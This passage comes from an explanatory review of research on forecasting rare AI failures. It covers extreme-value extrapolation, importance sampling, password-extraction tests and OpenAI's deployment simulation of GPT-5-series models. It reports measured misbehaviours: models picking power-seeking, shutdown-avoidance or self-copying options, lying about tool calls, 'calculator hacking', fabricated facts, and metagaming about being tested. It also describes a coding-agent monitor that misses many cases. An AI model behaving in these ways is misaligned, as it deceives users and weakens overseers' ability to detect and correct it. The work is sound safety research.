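2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with S, the share of test inputs that score at least as high.
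4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, and extend it to S = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected after release.

If the line holds, −log p for the worst input shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 inputs and one in 10,000 among 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing −log p by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in inputs gives the forecast.

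| Number of inputs | −log p of the worst input | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 0.065 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. Continuing the hundredfold growth in p would instead give 1% among 10,000 inputs, 100% among 100,000, and an impossible probability after that. But the forecast is still sensitive to a single measurement. If the highest value among the 1,000 inputs had been 0.00003, about a third of the value in the table, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would drop from 0.017 to 0.003. Jones and colleagues fit ten points rather than two, but they acknowledge that the result still depends on which inputs are in the test set.

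The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is close to a straight line at high scores. The reason for choosing Gumbel is an analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls along a power law as it trains for longer, and drawing more inputs and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is only a reason to try the line, so experiments are needed to show whether it fits.

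### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the same line, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, which is 0.017 for 100,000 inputs in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the example line gives a frequency of about one input in 2.4 billion.

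The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single input looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 inputs has an elicitation probability (the probability that it produces the failure) of 0.00001, that chance is 63%. The failure rate is a different measure, the average elicitation probability over all uses.

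### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a separate model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of ten chemical and nine biological substances. Jones and colleagues divided these queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and large "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used a small set to forecast the worst query in each large one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

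A second group of experiments involved no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts covering 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a business might use to set up an assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power (41 questions), avoiding shutdown (33) and copying itself elsewhere (33). The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

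The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Behaviour and quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk (1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
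| Misaligned choices, worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally far off, and a developer with a single test set can't tell which kind of forecast they have. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline hardly improved.

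The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. For dangerous information, the line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. The baseline mostly reflects ordinary queries, which are weak evidence about extreme ones. Its error on behaviour frequency grew from 3.3 with 100 tests to 4.0 with 1,000.

The power-seeking results look far better than the others, partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error in orders of magnitude. A forecast would be most useful when no system prompt in the test set raises the probability of the misaligned option above one half. In those cases, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged the answers over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They also caution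 that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model does when it can respond freely.

The misuse experiments have a similar gap. Most of them measured the probability of one particular sentence, or of a keyword within it, because this can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling. Answers that gave the same information in other words didn't count. In a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as a failure if the keyword appeared anywhere. The average worst-query error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When the highest failure probability was below one half in testing but above it in the larger set, the forecast correctly put it above one half 75% of the time.

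In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger sample from the same generator as the tests, at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 3,000 tests to a year of use at a million conversations a day would mean extending the line more than 100,000-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold over longer distances, but they didn't test this, which would take millions or billions of queries.

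### When the tests miss a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They took prompts that the collection marks as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. Across eleven open models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest score was too low every time. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set was only eight times as large. (They chose the example to show a large error. It was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets.)

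These results conflict with the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found, and a proof by Schwarzer and Niekum helps explain why. They split the error into parts, one of which is noise from having few test inputs. This noise usually pushes the forecast up. The method treats the highest of 100 scores as roughly a one-in-100 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer, so the fitted line is too steep and the forecast too high.

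Another part of the error arises when the scores don't follow a straight line. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than the line at the extreme, and too high if they level off. Even normally distributed scores don't form a straight line on this scale, although their largest values approach the Gumbel distribution as the sample grows.

The most worrying case is a deployment that includes a rare, high-risk kind of input missing from the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a model to keep a password secret and scoring prompts by the chance that the model revealed it. An especially effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of each set on average. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more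 carefully could not reveal the especially effective ones.

This can happen even with a representative sample. The tests and the deployment prompts came from the same mix, and the rare kind of input was missing from the tests by chance. The arithmetic of the zero-failure bound therefore also applies to kinds of input. A developer needs about 30,000 test inputs for a 95% chance of including a kind that makes up one input in 10,000. The line can reduce the number of tests needed only if the worst inputs after release belong to kinds that the tests already contain.

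Context shift makes the forecast even less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error (measured on log-probabilities) rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two mixes of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference, yet have worst cases that differ by an arbitrarily large amount once the number of uses is large enough. So even if test traffic and live traffic look alike overall, a forecast of the worst case may not carry over.

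They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into small test sets and large deployment sets, forecast one from the other, and adjust the model to reduce the error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest probability of revealing the password. The method requires scores on deployment-sized sets during training, and they trained language models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

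### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

Extrapolation depends on good estimates of the elicitation probabilities themselves, and brute force is expensive. If a question leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 answers have a 95% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They make a temporary version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference:

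estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if a grading model labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model generates that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version generates it.

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully one time in ten. About 50 of 500 answers are then harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a failure on average, because the original model is on average a thousandth as likely to write it. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. This estimate uses about 50 harmful answers, whereas sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have produced none.

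The unsafe version has to resemble the original in other respects. If the two write very differently, a few answers with very large weights dominate the sum and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activity while it writes, and they use a tenth of the queries to find settings that give steady estimates. On 313 harmful queries and five open models, 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their experiments, which included smaller tests of flattery and of invented facts in response to harmless questions, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. In those smaller tests, the saving was larger for the rarer behaviour.

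The comparison can't confirm the smallest published estimates, which are as low as five in a trillion. A query with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer has a 90% chance of producing none in 10,000 tries, so brute force can't check estimates below about that level.

The earlier 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same brute-force samples. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of queries with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% when counting only the most likely answer to 17.9% after 10,000 samples. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 16.6% to 99.5%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on single answers but was ten percentage points lower after 10,000 samples, so one answer per query was not enough to rank the models.

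These percentages depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a query that produced only harmless answers would still have a 63% chance of having at least one marked harmful in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues list grading errors among their limitations. A grader that is accurate enough for a benchmark with a few hundred answers may not be accurate enough for failures this rare.

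### The effect of rewording

Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much the wording of a question matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, none meant to trick the tested model, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. Estimates for the same query often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the riskiest paraphrase.

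Direct sampling supported the estimates. On a subset of 100 queries, with 100 answers to each, the original wordings drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 11% of queries, and the riskiest of 25 paraphrases did so for 61%. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the figures were 5% and 31%. A typical paraphrase would have a smaller effect, but users will ask the same thing in thousands of ways, and some will use the risky wordings by accident. A forecast that measures one probability per topic, using a single phrasing, can therefore be badly wrong even if every topic has its correct share of the tests.

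Testing many wordings partly addresses this. Angell and colleagues pooled all 7,725 paraphrases, put 30% in an evaluation set and used the estimates from that set to predict the chance that at least one of n unseen queries would exceed a given risk level. If F is the share of evaluation queries at or below that level, the predicted chance is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions matched the results on the held-out queries well.

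This test was easy, though, because the random split put paraphrases of nearly every question on both sides, so the predictions never had to cover a new topic. The formula also uses only the risk levels in the evaluation set, so it assigns zero probability to a query worse than any already tested. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such queries with their line.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output directly

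An earlier line of work uses models that always give their most likely answer, so only the inputs are random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often such a model would produce one particular token (a word or word fragment) in response to random text. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of artificial text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They gave each estimation method 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

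The experiments compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects its estimate for the effect of the search. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values on ordinary text, without searching for such inputs. It splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different records as if they were independent. This turns a few tens of thousands of records into billions of synthetic ones, some of which would produce the rare token.

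Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because some failures may be practically impossible to find by search. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. It is possible to calculate how often a chosen code should occur even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

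These methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a correction fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

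They also introduce a new estimator that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event becomes six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. On the same kind of small models, the new method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

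Researchers differ on whether a tendency to overestimate is useful in a safety forecast. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks. Schwarzer and Niekum's training method penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, because they argue that an overestimate is not a dependable safety margin if its size varies with the test set and the model. They prefer to make an accurate forecast and add an explicit margin. That seems better when the forecast's error can be measured, but when it can't, an estimator known to overestimate at least gives less false reassurance.

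Other recent work tries to relax the practical requirements. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics. According to Angell and colleagues, these methods apply to rare behaviour in general, but the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which estimates how often prompts lead to a behaviour and maps the kinds of prompt that cause the most severe cases. RARETRAP treats the model as a black box, whereas the method used by Angell and colleagues requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

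### Reasoning models, long tasks and changed models

The experiments mostly concern single, short replies. The measurement that took Jones and colleagues the least computation was the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to calculate when the sentence comes straight after the question. But many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability then depends on every chain of reasoning that could lead to the sentence, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling. Angell and colleagues tested only models without a reasoning stage. They show how to extend their formula to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, but haven't tested the extension.

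Longer texts also make importance sampling harder. The weight p(x)/q(x) is a product with one factor for each token. If each token were 1% more likely under p than under q, the weight after 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. An agent on a long task may write far more than 1,000 tokens, and what it reads depends on its earlier actions. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user. The estimate would then also depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones, which brings back the problem of context shift.

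Jones and colleagues leave context shift for later work. They say attackers may adapt to the model, and users may take up new tasks as models improve. They hope that past queries will often be representative enough, or that a small trial release can provide more representative ones. Their simulated attackers wrote all their queries in advance, without reacting to the model's replies.

None of these forecasts was tested across a system change either. The same weights produced both the test results and the "deployment" results, so the failure mechanism stayed the same by design. In one version of their training experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum tried to alter the model as little as possible, and its output probabilities on ordinary prompts barely moved. The highest probability of revealing a new password still fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average. That training targeted the rare failures,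 and an ordinary update might affect them less or make them more likely. But the result shows that two versions of a model can behave almost identically in everyday use and differ several hundredfold in their worst-case failure probability, so a line fitted to one version may be useless for the next.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. The developer would refit the line as real queries arrive and use the highest elicitation probability seen so far to indicate how close the model is to a failure. The forecast would then depend less on test inputs chosen in advance. This would work across updates only if the developer recorded which served version produced each score and started a new fit whenever that version changed.

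## Forecasts checked against behaviour after release

In the experiments on rare failures, the "deployment" was a larger sample from the same source as the tests. OpenAI ran a harder test of its own forecasts by predicting how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measuring how often they did after release. OpenAI staff made and checked the forecasts, and an OpenAI model graded the outcomes. Outsiders can't repeat the check because the conversations are private.

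### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps for using conversations with Y, the model people use now, to forecast how a new model, X, will behave.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let X write the next reply in a setting that imitates the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
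4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading instruction for each kind, and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

In the sum over contexts, this method combines w(c) from the old model's users with q(c) from the new model, so the sample is representative only if people use the new model much as they used the old one. The method also replaces just one reply per conversation, so it does not capture how a user would react to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

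The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The results therefore don't cover most agent work, or the work on users' files in the earlier example.

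The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, both before and after release. If this grader makes the same mistakes both times, a forecast can match the measured rate even though both are wrong.

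### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two forecasts that required less work. The first assumes that each failure will be as common in the new model as it was in the last one. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, which OpenAI already ran before releases. To convert GPT-5.4's score on this set into a failure rate in use, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the three earlier models' scores to their measured rates. They could do this for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

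For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts, scoring rule and hypotheses before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to adjust a method until it appears to work. The outcomes came from the period between 7 and 21 days after release. They filed the first version of the registration on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release, although the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it) is dated 5 March. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the main forecasts were made after release but without knowledge of the results.

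After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two errors that had made the simulation look better than it was. One was in the Challenging Prompts calculation, and the other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The June version of their paper lists the results at each stage. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than the baseline.

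| Version of the analysis | Categories won against "no change" | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The first forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. The revised ones clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but the corrections removed much of that advantage. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

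One forecast from the time of release is also public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that about 46.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. The rate in use was expected to be lower, because other safeguards act on top of the model's own training. The study later measured a rate of 63.4, against its own revised forecast of 36.5. If the grading was the same, the more realistic replay made this forecast less accurate.

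### Which failures would become more common

The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine categories of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. When Williams and colleagues included the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all tracked categories, including deception, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with large changes.

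The gap between 12 and 7 correct forecasts is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. Every model passed every extremism test, so the set predicted no change. The zero-failure bound explains this weakness of a small test set, which differs from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, in which the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. The other nine come from releases that the researchers analysed afterwards.

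Some accounts of the study blur these distinctions. A forum summary by Williams and colleagues presents the 92% success rate as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% straight after describing the 20 categories, although that figure covers only nine of them. The article also omits the comparison with "no change".

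The simulation got the direction of change wrong in only one case, sexual content in GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Challenging Prompts also wrongly predicted a decrease.

### How common the failures would be

To predict how many failures will occur, a developer needs the simulated rate to be close to the real one, not just a correct forecast of whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

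| Category | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best at forecasting how often the model would lie about tools. This failure became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the increase to within 5%.

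The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In a million replies, the forecast rate would produce 17 cases and the measured rate 352. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The errors also tend to be underestimates, including the nine largest for GPT-5.4 in the published figures. If the errors in each category were independent, the nine largest would rarely all fall in the same direction. In a safety forecast, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it.

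Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, but the categories differ so much in frequency that almost any sensible forecast would score well. GPT-5.4 produced about 150 times as many fabricated facts as remarks about being tested, and GPT-5.2 also fabricated facts far more often than it made such remarks. The published GPT-5.4 figures alone give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as forecasts, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

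So the simulation's failure to beat "no change" overall, with 11 wins in 20 and a p-value of 0.66, is not surprising. The registered score also gives more weight to common failures. If a failure occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

Under this rule, a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counted more against the simulation than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The loss on fabricated facts almost equalled the gain on lying about tools, so the overall result depends heavily on a few categories.

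Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat a forecast of "no change" in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, however, because "no change" must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category of the first group. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group, either. The stronger argument for the simulation is that it sometimes warned of an increase, which a forecast of "no change" can never do.

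### A line through past releases

Fitting a trend curve is another low-effort alternative, and the published rates are enough to try it. For extremism, the measured rates per 100,000 replies were 0.1 for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The table shows what several methods would have predicted for the last two models from the models before them.

| Method | GPT-5.2 (measured 0.8) | GPT-5.4 (measured 4.6) |
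|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Straight line | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Straight line on a logarithmic scale | 40 | 4.3 |
| Deployment simulation | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The logarithmic line's forecast is nearly perfect for GPT-5.4 but fifty times too high for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 forecast is also sensitive to GPT-5's very low rate. If that rate had been 0.5 per 100,000 instead of 0.1, a difference of four replies in a million, the forecast would have been 1.5. Spacing the models by release date instead of counting releases raises the forecast to about 8. Rates this low are also measured imprecisely, because 0.8 per 100,000 is only one or two cases in 200,000 conversations.

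Extremism is the most erratic category, but the others are similarly unstable. Across all nine disallowed-content categories, the median error for GPT-5.4 is 1.3 with the logarithmic line, 1.4 with "no change" and 1.5 with the simulation. For GPT-5.2, it is 2.3 with the line, 1.3 with "no change" and 1.9 with the simulation. A developer who picked the method that had worked best for GPT-5.2 would have used "no change" and missed a more than fivefold rise in extremism.

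Misbehaviour rates moved up and down between releases because each model came from a new round of training. The rate of hate content, for example, went from 11.4 to 38.0, then to 17.8 and 39.0. No one could predict the effect of the next round of training from the first three rates. The simulation at least runs the new model, which is why it could predict that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

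### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because people used the new model differently or because the replay differed from the live product. To tell these causes apart, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

- The replay error compares GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 in real use. The mix of contexts is the same, so any difference comes from the replay.
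- The context error compares GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 replayed on its own. The replay is the same, so any difference comes from the conversations.

The total error is the product of the two errors. If the replay halves the estimated failure rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, where the total error was a factor of 21, the replay must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. The system they tested was therefore not quite the one that users received, even though the model's weights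 were the same.

Context shift was the smaller problem here, which is encouraging for the assumption that the sample is representative. But the conditions were favourable, because the two models were adjacent in one series and the outcome window closed three weeks after release, before users had much time to develop new habits. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

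### Rates that move within one release

The misbehaviour rate being forecast also changes after release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for each of the three earlier models, leaving out weeks with little data. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. The largest changes, however, were between models.

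The weekly variation makes the meaning of a "measured rate" less clear, because a forecast for the second and third weeks after release may be right for those weeks but wrong for the next two months. It is also not enough to identify which assumption failed. Users may have brought different conversations, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in use, so the weekly numbers combine context shift and system change. Separating them would require replaying the same conversations through each version of the system.

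The researchers took their conversations from a long period of past use. They now think using only the most recent ones might have been better, but they note that the prompt updates make this conclusion uncertain too.

### New kinds of failure

The forecasts so far cover known types of failure. A new model may also misbehave in a way no one has seen before, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. OpenAI reports that this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour of any model in the study.

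*Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, had described an early version of the method in December 2025. According to OpenAI, that work could predict whether a failure rate was about to rise sharply. The paper also reported calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation as deceptive behaviours of GPT-5.1. The later study found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The researchers call this limited evidence that the search would find other behaviours, because they ran it retrospectively and calculator hacking was common.

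For GPT-5.4, they had registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misalignment would occur above a certain rate, and an audit of real conversations found none. The rate follows from the sample size. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the overall chance of missing one below 5%, each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. When the expected number of cases is 20, that chance is almost exactly 0.5%. The threshold is therefore

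20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%,

or one reply in 35,000. A failure just below this threshold could still occur 28 times in a million replies. One half as common would have only about a 54% chance of appearing ten times. A pre-release simulation with 200,000 conversations would, by the same reasoning, have a threshold of 0.01%, or 100 cases in a million.

OpenAI gives a much lower minimum rate for measuring a behaviour, at one in 200,000 messages. A few hundred thousand conversations would probably contain one or two examples of a failure that rare, which is enough if a grading instruction for it already exists, but recognising an unfamiliar pattern takes more examples.

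The assumption that the audit notices any behaviour with ten examples may be too generous. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related check on the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents, which scores the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The company removed the description of one known category of misbehaviour at a time and tested whether the monitor still flagged it. Of the cases that had scored 3, the monitor rated 95% at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, so they would have missed many of these cases.

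### Evaluation awareness in tests and in use

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. They also searched its reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

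| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
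| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

On every measure, the simulation is much closer to real use than the alignment tests are. The similar percentages don't prove that a model could never tell simulated conversations from real ones, because nobody asked it to compare the two directly in this experiment. Most false alarms in real conversations occurred when users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

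The simulated rates of explicit test awareness and metagaming are lower than the real ones. To explain this, a commenter in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' summary suggested that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, prompt remarks about being tested. A replay without realistic tools may contain fewer of these surprises. If so, the lower rates would be another sign that the replay is imperfect.

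Lower evaluation awareness did not make the forecasts accurate. The model almost never identified the simulation as a test, but the calculator-hacking forecast was still off by a factor of 21.

### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which can depend on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent.

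They gave the simulating model access to several sources:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could receive the same result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only versions of network services.

To check realism, the researchers gave a second GPT-5.4 model, the judge, a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds.

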